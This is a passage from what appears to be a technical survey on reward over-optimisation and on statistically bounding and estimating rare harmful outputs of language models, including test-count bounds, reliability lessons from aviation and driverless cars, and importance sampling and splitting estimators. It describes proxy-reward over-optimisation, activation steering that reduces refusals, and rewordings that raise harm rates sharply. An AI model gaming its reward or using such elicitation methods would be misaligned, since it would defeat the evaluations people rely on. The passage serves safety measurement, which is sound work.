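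The paper's positive result needs stronger assumptions. If X and V are both light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true utility grows without bound as the developer relaxes the penalty. Independence means that the size of the error is unrelated to the quality of the answer, which Kwa and colleagues say seems false in practice. This assumption is also hard to weaken. In one of their examples, quality follows a normal distribution, the errors average zero at every level of quality, and only answers within one standard deviation of the mean quality have errors. Selecting for a very high reward then yields mediocre answers with large errors, and the gain in quality vanishes.

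In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, had heavy-tailed or light-tailed rewards. The rewards looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, for Pythia on 30,000 random token sequences and for Starling on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's rewards on random sequences were ambiguous. A search for high-reward sequences also found none that would raise the mean reward much while adding little KL divergence. Using the best one for 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by about 0.02. However, 30,000 samples are too few to reveal much about answers that occur once in a billion, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their search could have missed a heavy tail.

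Later work mostly agrees about the tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes common open reward models as often approximately light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompt, so it had to make the rewards heavy-tailed artificially to study the danger. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) looked directly for reward over-optimisation, where the proxy score keeps rising while true performance falls. It applied best-of-n to public pools of 32 answers per prompt, from four models on five kinds of task, scored by learned reward models. Failures in the top-ranked answers were rare, and all occurred in code generation.

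Optimising against a proxy can reduce performance even when the proxy's errors have light tails. Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normally distributed but vary most on the worst answers, best-of-n with a large enough n does worse than picking at random. A grader that is least reliable on harmful answers would have errors like this. In one simulated case where performance fell, the proxy still ranked pairs of answers correctly 83% of the time.

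Of Gui and colleagues' results, the one about unseen tails is the most relevant to rare harm. Suppose two graders behave identically except on the top-scoring share δ of answers. The true performance of best-of-n under the two graders differs by at most nδ times the range of the true reward, the same factor of n as before. A defect in the top millionth of answers will therefore almost certainly not appear in a pool of 32, but it can dominate the results at n = 1,000,000. Gui and colleagues conclude that no finite pool can be used to show that performance will keep rising once n exceeds the pool's size.

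### Low error and large regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) examine whether making a reward model more accurate is enough to ensure that optimising it produces a good policy. They measure the model's expected error on the data distribution and the resulting policy's regret, which is how far its true reward falls short of the best policy's. They prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret even in the worst case. But they also prove that for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow large regret. They call low error combined with large regret an error-regret mismatch.

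Suppose a question has a finite list of answers, and the optimised policy always gives the one with the highest learned reward. If that answer's true reward is lower than the best answer's by R (the regret), the reward model must have overrated the chosen answer, underrated the best one, or both, by at least R in total. If every answer makes up at least a share s of the data, these mistakes add at least sR to the average error. An average error of ε therefore guarantees that the regret is at most ε/s. When the rarest answer makes up one millionth of the data, this bound guarantees a regret below 0.1 only if the average error is below one ten-millionth.

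Suppose the reward model's average error must be at most 0.001, and one dangerous answer makes up a millionth of the data. That answer's true reward is 0, but the model gives it 1. The model scores every other answer correctly, and the best of them is worth 0.9. Its average error is therefore one in a million, a thousand times smaller than the limit. But the optimised policy always gives the dangerous answer, so optimisation raises the probability of failure from one in a million to 1.

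This is possible because the theorem covers every reward model with a low enough average error, including the worst one. The theorem does not show that ordinary training tends to produce such a model. But a claim that harm is at most some small number requires ruling that model out, and a low average error is not enough to do so.

Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist under the kinds of regularisation that developers commonly use in RLHF, such as a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The reason lies in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which Beirami and colleagues restate. The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β), where r is the learned reward, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose β is 0.1 and all the harmless answers have a learned reward of 0.9. A dangerous answer with a reference probability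 of one in a million then makes up half of the optimised policy's output if its learned reward is about 2.3. That error in the learned reward adds only about two millionths to the average error under the reference policy.

If the learned reward is capped at 1, the dangerous answer's density ratio is at most e^((1 − 0.9)/0.1), or about 2.7. For any query, the ratio is at most e^((highest reward − mean reward)/β), where the mean is taken over the reference policy's answers. A KL penalty combined with a capped reward can therefore limit density ratios, which a KL budget alone does not. However, this limit is sensitive to β. With the same rewards, a β of 0.01 allows a p′ of about 2.2%, and a β of 0.005 allows 99.8%. The formula describes the exact optimum, and real training may stop somewhere else.

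### Coverage

These examples lack good coverage. Coverage is how well the reference policy or the training data represent the answers that the optimised policy will give. Where it is poor, the reward model can be badly wrong about those answers with almost no increase in its average error.

The regret bound in Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), *Best-of-Tails*, includes two terms that depend on the reference policy. One grows when the reference policy seldom produces the best answers, since sampling then has little chance of finding them. The other multiplies the reward model's error by a factor that grows as the new policy moves away from the reference. The second term matters more for rare harm because it concerns whatever the new policy actually does.

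Training data need to cover bad answers as well as good ones. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) studies training on pairs of answers in which a person has marked one as better. When a poor answer appears only once in the data, a labeller may mark it as preferred by chance. The paper proves that this single sample can lead many common training methods to a very bad policy, even when the data cover the good answers thoroughly.

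Loss of coverage can quickly do damage in best-of-n sampling. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which best-of-n's regret is at least about 0.17 × √n times the reward model's error. At n = 1,000, this lower bound is more than five times the error, and with a hundred times as many samples it would be ten times larger.

Coverage can also collapse during training while the score rises. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simple case under REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. The best answer has a reward of 1, a second answer has 1 − 3ε, and all the others have 0. The reference policy gives the second answer twice the probability of the best one. Training moves probability from the zero-reward answers mostly to the second answer. The probability of the best answer falls to the order of e^(−1/(4√ε)) before it recovers,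 and the expected reward rises throughout this phase. For ε = 0.0001, that expression is about one in 70 billion.

If the second answer were a harmful one that the grader marked down by only 3ε, a developer watching the score would see steady progress while the safe answer almost disappeared. The example shows how training can lose a safe alternative, but not how it would find a one-in-a-million harm, because the harmful answer has to be common at the start.

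### Chi-squared penalties and occupancy

One response is to replace KL with a measure that gives more weight to large density ratios. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average density ratio over the new policy's answers, minus 1. KL averages the logarithm of that ratio, so an answer that becomes 10,000 times more likely enters the average as 9.2 in KL and as 10,000 in χ².

This gives a better limit on rare events. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard bound on averages of products,

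p′ ≤ p + √(χ² × p).

For best-of-n, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a cap on a related divergence that implies χ² ≤ n²/(2n − 1) − 1, which is about 499 for n = 1,000. We can now compare all three limits for the same procedure:

| Known about best-of-1,000 | Limit on p′ when p is one in a million | Limit on p′ when p is one in a trillion |
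|---|---|---|
| No density ratio above 1,000 | 0.1% | one in a billion |
| χ² at most 499 | about 2.2% | about 0.002% |
| KL at most 5.9 nats | about 48% | about 23% |

As the last column shows, making the reference policy a million times safer lowers the density-ratio limit by a factor of a million and the χ² limit by a factor of a thousand, but only halves the KL limit. The χ² limit is still useful only when χ² is very small. To guarantee that p rises no more than tenfold from one in a million, χ² has to stay below about 0.00008.

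The same inequality bounds the reward model's error. If the model's root-mean-square error under the reference policy is ε, its average error under the new policy is at most √(1 + χ²) × ε. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses a result of this kind to justify a training method with a χ² penalty, because it limits the reward model's error on another policy's answers, given its error on the reference policy's.

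Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this idea into a guarantee about the true reward. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the reference policy. Measuring each reward in its own standard deviations under that policy, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If the same proxy gain requires a χ² of 4, the lower bound becomes −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. A developer can estimate this bound without access to the true reward during training if r is known.

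When harm is rare, r limits what the theorem can guarantee about it. Assistant B's grader catches every dangerous answer and gives it 0, but harm is so rare that the correlation between the score and the absence of harm is only about 0.0045. If we take the absence of harm as the true reward, the theorem guarantees an improvement only when the proxy gain is within about 0.001% of the largest gain that χ² allows. If we take overall quality as the true reward, r can be high and the guarantee useful, but quality can rise while the rate of harm increases from one in a million to one in a thousand.

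Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty to compare the occupancy measures of the trained and reference policies, which are the distributions of situations and actions that each policy encounters over time. The usual RLHF penalty compares the policies' choices of action in each situation, but small changes in action can add up. In the paper's simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference policy by the usual measure, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The paper proves that, in general, almost no penalty on action choices alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

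The experiments support the change. In the diabetes simulation, the reference policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands), and unrestricted training on the proxy lowered it to −599. Training with a χ² penalty on actions gave −74.8, slightly worse than no training, while a χ² penalty on occupancy raised the reward to −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. Replacing χ² with KL in the occupancy penalty made less difference, giving −48.9. In RLHF, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. From a starting point of 16.37, training reached 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL, a gap smaller than the variation between KL runs.

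These figures somewhat overstate how well all the penalties work, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each one at the strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer with only a proxy could not identify. The figures are also average rewards, so they don't measure how often any rare event occurred. Nobody can calculate an occupancy divergence exactly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to estimate it from sampled behaviour. Such an estimate is likely to be least accurate for situations that almost never appear in the samples.

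For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of comparison are the same, because the answer affects no later situations. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ as developers train language models over whole conversations and with tools. Such an agent is in the same position as the quantilizer that takes six actions in a row, where each step stayed within its limit but the whole sequence did not.

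## What tests without a failure can show

All the limits on harm after optimisation depend on p, the probability of the harmful event under the reference policy, which a developer has to estimate from a finite number of tests. The developer can also test the optimised model directly. Often no test produces the harmful event. How high its probability could still be then depends on the number of tests, provided that each is an independent draw from the test distribution and that the grader would have caught any harm. For an agent that acts over many steps, one test is one whole task.

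### The rule of three

Like n independent interactions in deployment, n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. A high p makes a clean result unlikely, so we can rule out any p that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The cutoff solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −2.996, and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At 99% confidence it is about 4.6/n.

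Showing that p is at most one in a million takes three million clean tests. If p were exactly one in a million, a billion uses would produce a thousand failures on average. The true p may be far lower, but these tests can't show that. To show that the expected number of failures is at most one, a developer needs three times as many clean tests as the deployment will have uses. Showing that the chance of any failure across a billion independent uses is below 1% would take about 300 billion clean tests.

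A model also has to be much safer than the bound to have a good chance of passing. A model with a failure probability of one in ten million, a tenth of the bound, would still fail at least one of the three million tests 26% of the time.

The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the method to tests with some failures. If k of the n tests fail, the upper bound is the p at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

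Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i tests fail. When failures are rare, this gives:

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound on p | Tests needed to show p is at most one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17.0 million |

The full interval also has a lower end, the value of p at which k or more failures would be equally unlikely. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% for each end, so with no failures its upper end is 3.7/n instead of 3/n. With one failure in three million tests, the interval runs from about eight in a billion to nearly two in a million.

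Narrowing that range takes many more tests. Kim, Gu and colleagues calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) that ordinary sampling needs about ten million runs to estimate a p of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that value. Other estimators can need far fewer runs, as the next section explains.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Critical systems in civil aircraft must often have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider this requirement reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. But they worry that nobody can show in advance that complex software meets it.

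*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that fails on one ten-hour flight in a billion. A single copy would run for about ten billion hours, or over a million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies side by side would still take 114 years on average to produce a failure. Testing is practical if the system rarely receives an input and each test is quick. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the average test time falls to 16 days. This exception doesn't cover a popular chat assistant, which receives billions of queries a day.

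Fixing the faults found in testing improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, reaching a mean time to failure of 289 time units took 22 times that long in testing, and reaching 1,054 units took 70 times that longer mean. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

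A good record with earlier products adds only modest confidence in a new one. Suppose ten earlier models from the same training process all met a safety target, and the developer began with no view about how often the process succeeds. The chance that the next model also meets the target is then 11/12, or about 92%, by a standard formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, (n + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of earlier successes. Even this figure assumes that the new model resembles the old ones and that someone has shown that the old ones met the target.

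In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by the main message of their work from 20 years earlier. Faster computers had made much longer tests feasible, but Littlewood and Strigini argued that confidence in the results then depends more on the trustworthiness of the test equipment and of the "oracle", which decides whether an output is correct. For a language model, the oracle is the grader. If it catches only half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n tests with no detected failure doubles from 3/n to 6/n. They also denied later writers' claims that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it.

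*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies the same calculation to driverless cars. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If the cars were as deadly as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over which they would cause about 96 deaths.

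Waymo reports that its driverless taxis had covered over 270 million miles by the end of June 2026. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's minimum of 275 million, but Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* says the company still has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately. Whether a death counts against those miles depends on the definition of failure. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an article on Tucson.com, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. Counting that death as a failure would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

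### What a prior adds

The rule of three uses only the test results. A Bayesian analysis also uses a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the developer believed about p before testing. After n clean tests, the analysis multiplies the prior weight on each value of p by (1 − p)^n and rescales the weights to add up to 1. This nearly eliminates the weight on values far above 1/n but barely changes the relative weights of values far below it. After a million clean tests, for example, the relative probability of a p of one in a billion and a p of one in ten billion still depends almost entirely on the prior.

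This matters a great deal when the deployment is much larger than the test. Suppose the prior probability that p is below x equals x^a. With a = 1, belief is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a smaller a puts more of it close to zero. After n clean tests, the chance that the next N uses are also clean is about (n/(n + N))^a. For a million clean tests followed by a billion uses:

| a | Prior chance that p is below one in a billion | 95% upper limit on p after the test | Chance that all billion uses are clean |
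|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one in a billion | 3.0 in a million | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.003% | 1.9 in a million | 3% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.6 in a million | 50% |

The test results are the same in every row, yet the three upper limits differ by a factor of five and the chance of a clean deployment differs by a factor of 500.

With the even prior, a system that has run without failure for any length of time has only a 50% chance of running that long again without failure. Littlewood and Strigini derive this result for hours of operation, then consider what an assessor would have to believe beforehand to conclude, from 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has a 50% chance of lasting another million. One prior that leads to this conclusion already gave the system a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, so the test raised the assessor's confidence by only four percentage points.

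### The worst prior that fits stated beliefs

Few developers could defend a precise prior. Reliability researchers at City, University of London developed conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only one or two stated beliefs. It uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among all those consistent with these beliefs.

Suppose a developer is 80% sure that p is at most one in ten million, and is willing to say nothing else. The developer wants to know how confident to be, after n clean tests, that p is at most one in a million. The worst prior puts the 80% exactly at one in ten million, the highest value that the belief allows. It puts the other 20% just above one in a million, where it violates the target but is as hard as possible for clean tests to rule out. The resulting confidence is

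0.8(1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ / (0.8(1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ + 0.2(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ).

This is 91% after a million clean tests and reaches 95% after about 1.7 million, compared with three million under the rule of three. (This 95% is a degree of belief about one model, not the success rate of a procedure.)

Clean tests can raise the guaranteed confidence only because the developer's initial belief is stricter than the target. If the developer had been 80% sure only that p met the target of at most one in a million, the worst prior would put all its weight just on either side of that value. Clean results would be almost equally likely on both sides, so the guaranteed confidence would stay at 80% however many tests were run.

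A developer might instead believe that a system has no fault at all. Littlewood and Strigini argue that good engineering practice is evidence for this belief, because its purpose is to remove faults altogether rather than to reach a particular failure rate. Suppose the developer is 80% sure that p, the probability of failure per use, is exactly zero, and the system then passes a million tests. The worst prior for a deployment of a billion uses puts the other 20% near one in a hundred million. At that rate, a million tests would probably produce no failures, but a billion uses would almost certainly produce at least one. The chance of a failure in deployment could therefore be just under 20%, almost the same as before the tests.

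The belief that the system may be perfect keeps the estimated chance of any failure below 20% however long the deployment lasts, which the test alone could not do. But that belief makes little sense for a language model that samples freely, and would better suit a small, fixed program that restricts what the model can send.

### How developers lose the guarantee

The rule of three assumes that a developer chooses one model, draws n fresh tests and looks at the result once. Ordinary development breaks these conditions in several ways.

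The most damaging mistake is to fix a model and rerun the same test. Suppose a model with a p of one in 10,000 fails on 300 of three million prompts. The developer adds a rule that blocks those 300 exact prompts, and the next run is clean. The rule of three would now give an upper bound of one in a million, but p is still about one in 10,000, which is 100 times higher. Retraining on the 300 failures would probably reduce p more than blocking them, but rerunning the old prompts can't measure how much more. Littlewood and Strigini add that a fix can introduce a new fault of any size, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the fix is to run the changed software for a long time without failure. Each new version therefore needs a full test on fresh prompts, perhaps from replayed production traffic.

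Testing more versions raises the chance that one passes by luck, even if every test uses new prompts. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions on three million new prompts each, and every version fails on average once per million prompts. Each version has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The usual correction divides the permitted 5% error among the 20 tests, which leaves 0.25% for each. Each version then needs six million prompts without a failure instead of three million.

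With this correction, the developer can even reuse one secret set of prompts, as long as the only feedback is "pass" or "fail" and testing stops at the first pass. The correction no longer works once the developer sees which prompts failed, because the next version can then depend on them.

Stopping early causes a similar error within the test of a single model. Suppose a developer plans to stop after three million tests if there are no failures, after 4.7 million if there is one, or after 6.3 million if there are two. Each rule by itself is wrong at most 5% of the time, but together they pass a model with a p of one in a million about 9% of the time. Restarting the count after every failure is much worse. A developer who keeps testing a model with that same p is certain to get three million tests in a row without a failure eventually, after an average of about 19 million tests in total.

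A sequential test lets the developer check the results as often as they like. The statistician Abraham Wald developed one in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test, which compares how well two values of p fit the results so far. To show that p is below one in a million, the developer could start with a score of 1 and multiply it by (1 − 10⁻⁷)/(1 − 10⁻⁶) after each clean test, which raises it very slightly. Each failure divides the score by ten. If p is really one in a million or higher, the expected score never rises, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The developer can stop as soon as it reaches 20 and claim 95% confidence. With no failures, this takes about 3.3 million tests, about 10% more than the rule of three requires, and each failure adds about 2.6 million.

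None of these corrections help if the tests are near-copies of one another. A developer might write 3,000 scenarios and have a model paraphrase each one 1,000 times. If the wording doesn't affect whether the tested model fails, the three million results contain only 3,000 independent ones, and the bound is one in a thousand instead of one in a million. Repeated answers to the same prompt have the same problem, because they measure only that prompt's elicitation probability.

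Real failures cluster in this way. Kim and colleagues generated many versions of school maths problems by changing the names and numbers in templates. In one template about juggling balls, roughly 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b-low, a small open-weight model, occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. A test that kept this fraction at another value could vary the rest of the problem 100,000 times and still miss most of the failures. A safer calculation counts each independently drawn scenario as one test, and counts that test as a failure if the system fails on any paraphrase of the scenario.

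### Choosing a threshold and certifying a distribution

Developers often want to choose a setting as well as test it. For example, a filter might give each answer a danger score and block those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful answers but also more useful ones. The developer wants the highest threshold that keeps the rate of harmful answers getting through, which statisticians call the risk, below a target α. Picking the threshold that looks best on the test data is another case of repeated attempts.

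*Learn then Test*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2021, tests each threshold separately. The developer calculates how unlikely such good test results would be if the threshold's true risk were above α, then corrects for the number of thresholds. With probability at least 95%, every threshold the method accepts has a risk of at most α. This guarantee is "distribution-free", meaning that it holds whatever the shape of the distribution, but the test examples must be drawn independently from the distribution the filter will face.

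If α is one in a million and the 5% error is divided equally among 100 possible thresholds, accepting a threshold takes 7.6 million examples with no harmful answer getting through. A better approach is to test the thresholds in an order fixed in advance, starting with the strictest and stopping at the first one the test cannot accept. The error then doesn't have to be divided, so three million examples are enough, as in the rule of three.

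Conformal risk control, a related method from an overlapping group of researchers, needs fewer examples but gives a weaker guarantee. It requires that making the filter stricter never increases the harm. With n examples, the developer chooses the least strict threshold for which

(harmful answers let through + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for the next answer being harmful. The method guarantees a risk of at most α on average over the sets of examples the developer might have drawn, so the risk for a particular set may be higher. With 1,000 examples, the left-hand side can't fall below 1/1,001. If α is smaller than about 0.1%, no threshold satisfies the inequality, and the developer has to block every answer. An α of one in a million needs at least 999,999 examples.

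Other researchers certify a model's behaviour over a stated distribution of prompts. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) does this for biased answers to prompts that differ in the group of people they mention, and *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) does it for harmful answers in conversations. Both guarantees are probabilistic and apply only to the stated distribution, and they do not cover every prompt or conversation within it.

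Certificates like these can be very informative when failures are common. If 35 of 50 sampled conversations end in harm, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval shows that p is at least 55% on that distribution, which is enough reason not to deploy the model there. If none of the 50 ends in harm, a one-sided bound shows only that p is at most 5.8%. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* credits both papers with tying their measurements to specified inputs but finds that such methods lack the resolution to measure rare failures. Lowering the bound from 5.8% to one in a million would take about 60,000 times as many conversations, none ending in harm.

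## Estimating rare failures by changing how samples are drawn

Almost every sample in a test for rare failures is harmless, and each additional harmless sample does little to narrow the estimate of the failure rate. If n independent samples each fail with probability p, the measured failure rate has a standard error of about √(p/n). Dividing this by p gives a relative error of about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. Reducing the relative error to 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, or 100 million samples when p is one in a million.

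Rare-event estimators reduce the number of samples needed by drawing them in a way that makes failures common, then correcting the estimate for the change. Physicists and engineers have used them for decades, and researchers have recently adapted several to language models.

### Importance sampling

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model gives a harmful answer to some query, and also has a second model that gives harmful answers much more often. Statisticians call the distribution of the second model's answers the proposal. Let π(y) be the probability of answer y under the model the developer is testing, q(y) its probability under the proposal, and h(y) a function that is 1 for harmful answers and 0 for all others. Then

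p = Σ π(y) h(y) = Σ q(y) × (π(y)/q(y)) × h(y).

The last sum is an average over the proposal's answers. The developer can estimate it by drawing k answers from the proposal, scoring each harmful answer as its density ratio π(y)/q(y) and each harmless one as zero, and averaging the scores. This is importance sampling, and the density ratio is the answer's weight. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, if the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the tested model can.

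For example, let p be one in a million, and suppose the proposal makes every harmful answer 500,000 times more likely, so that half of its answers are harmful. Each harmful answer has a weight of two in a million. About half of 100 draws will be harmful, which gives an estimate near one in a million with a relative error of 10%. Plain sampling needs 100 million draws for the same precision.

The ideal proposal produces only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the tested model does: q*(y) = π(y)h(y)/p. Every weight then equals p, so a single draw gives p exactly. But the formula contains p, which is unknown, and sampling from q* is usually intractable. For any other proposal q, the squared relative error after k draws is χ²/k, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of q* from q, which some researchers also use as a training penalty. In the example, q* gives each harmful answer twice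 the probability that q does, so χ² is 1 and 100 draws give a relative error of √(1/100), or 10%.

A good proposal therefore has to fail often and in the same ways as the tested model. If it mostly produces harmful answers that the tested model would rarely give, those answers get tiny weights and add almost nothing to the estimate. Long answers make this harder because each weight is a product of the ratios of the two models' token probabilities, so small differences at each token multiply.

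### Steering a model towards harmful answers

Angell and colleagues make their proposals by shifting a model's internal activations while it runs, so that it refuses less often. To bring this steered model closer to the original, they can mix the two models' probabilities at each token. They can also let the original model write everything after the opening tokens. Those later tokens then have a ratio of exactly 1, so only the opening affects the weight. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers but also makes the weights more uneven. For each model, they chose the settings on a tenth of their 313 harmful requests and used the same settings for every request.

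The estimates were checked against plain sampling with 10,000 answers per request, or more than three million answers per model. This was the experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B eventually answered most of the requests harmfully. With repeated sampling, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer also rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. The ranking of models changed too, since Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request but less safe after about 1,000.

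Importance sampling matched the plain estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples drawn this way are enough to estimate a failure probability of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 plain samples would show no failure 95% of the time. They also tried 20 harmless but leading questions for each of two other faults, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily) and hallucination (making up facts). The reduction in samples was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

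The comparison tests only a limited range of probabilities. It excluded requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 samples, and ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 18 in 10,000. For one request to Phi-4, importance sampling gave an estimate of five in a trillion, and the experiment does not show whether such a small figure is even roughly right.

Grading errors also matter more at this scale. The steered model refuses less often than the original, so an ordinary refusal typically has a weight above 1. If the judge wrongly flags one such refusal among 500 samples, the estimate rises by at least 0.002, which outweighs any much smaller true probability.

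Even an exact estimate would apply only to one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The rewordings weren't designed to trick the tested models, yet the probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewording raised the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B from about one in eight million to 28%.

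The worst of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be too high, but ordinary sampling confirmed the effect. When 100 answers were sampled for each wording of 100 of the requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of their worst rewordings. For Phi-4, the share rose from 5% to 31%.

### Learning the proposal from failures

The cross-entropy method fits a proposal distribution to the failures already found. Kim and colleagues applied it to school maths problems made by filling in the names and numbers in a template. They used nine templates, each with about 100,000 versions, and p is the failure rate when all versions are equally likely.

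The method draws a batch of problems from a uniform distribution and keeps the ones the model gets wrong. It then makes the names and numbers in those problems more likely under the proposal, which is the distribution used to draw the next batch. It weights each failure by its probability under the uniform distribution divided by its probability under the current proposal, so that values the proposal already favours are not overcounted. It blends the result with the previous proposal to limit how much one batch can change it, then draws again. After ten rounds, Kim and colleagues mixed the learned proposal with the original uniform distribution. If a tenth of the mixture comes from the uniform distribution, no weight can exceed 10.

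How many problems the method saves depends on how concentrated the failures are. When Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite worked on a template about areas of fruit, 81% of its failures involved the number 35, and the method needed 156 times fewer problems than uniform sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. On another template, the same model failed 2.6% of the time with no such pattern, and the method needed as many problems as uniform sampling. Increasing the uniform share of the mixture from a tenth to a half reduced the best saving from 156 times to 83.

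Here, the model answers each problem several times, and a failure means that its most common answer is wrong. The saving on the fruit template was only 6% with 4 votes per problem, but 156-fold with 16. Voting removes random slips and leaves the mistakes the model makes consistently, which are easier for the method to find.

Kim and colleagues had stored answers to every version of each problem, so they knew the true rate almost exactly and could check their intervals against it. They report only settings in which about 98% or more of 100 repeated intervals contained the true rate. A developer who does not know the true rate cannot select settings this way, so the published savings somewhat overstate what that developer should expect.

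The method also needs failures to learn from, so the proposal stays the same if a batch contains none. When p is one in a million, even a batch of 100,000, the largest that Kim and colleagues used, has a 90% chance of containing no failures. Their title refers to "five nines", a failure rate of one in 100,000, but they report precise estimates mainly for rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Where a million problems produced no failure, they give only an upper limit of 5.3 in a million.

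### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting can start without any failures, but it needs a score that shows how close each response comes to one. It reaches the rare event through a series of more common ones. For example, the harmful event might be a score above some limit, with a probability of one in a million.

1. Draw 1,000 inputs at random, run the model on each and score the responses.
2. Set a threshold that the highest-scoring 100 exceed. The chance of exceeding it is about one in ten.
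3. Make small random changes to those 100 inputs until there are 1,000 again, undoing any change that takes the score back below the threshold.
4. Set a higher threshold that a tenth of the new set exceeds, and repeat until a tenth of the set exceeds the limit itself.

If this takes six levels, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The first level uses 1,000 inputs and each of the other five uses 900 new ones, for a total of 5,500. With that many plain samples, the chance of seeing at least one failure would be about 0.5%.

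The third step makes its random changes using Markov chain Monte Carlo, which accepts or rejects each change so that, over many steps, inputs above the threshold appear in the same relative proportions as in the original distribution. If the samples within each level were independent, the final estimate would have a relative error of about 23%, and plain sampling would need over 18 million inputs to match it. The true error is larger because inputs descended from the same ancestor resemble one another.

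### Splitting on the length of an answer

RARETRAP, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, uses splitting to estimate how often prompts make a model produce a very long or very repetitive answer. Small random changes are hard to define for text, so RARETRAP represents each prompt as 200 numbers drawn from a bell curve. It converts these numbers into 40 tokens with a fixed formula, based on how a small "surrogate" model represents its vocabulary. A slight change to the numbers changes some of the tokens. Because the formula is fixed, it also defines exactly how likely each prompt is.

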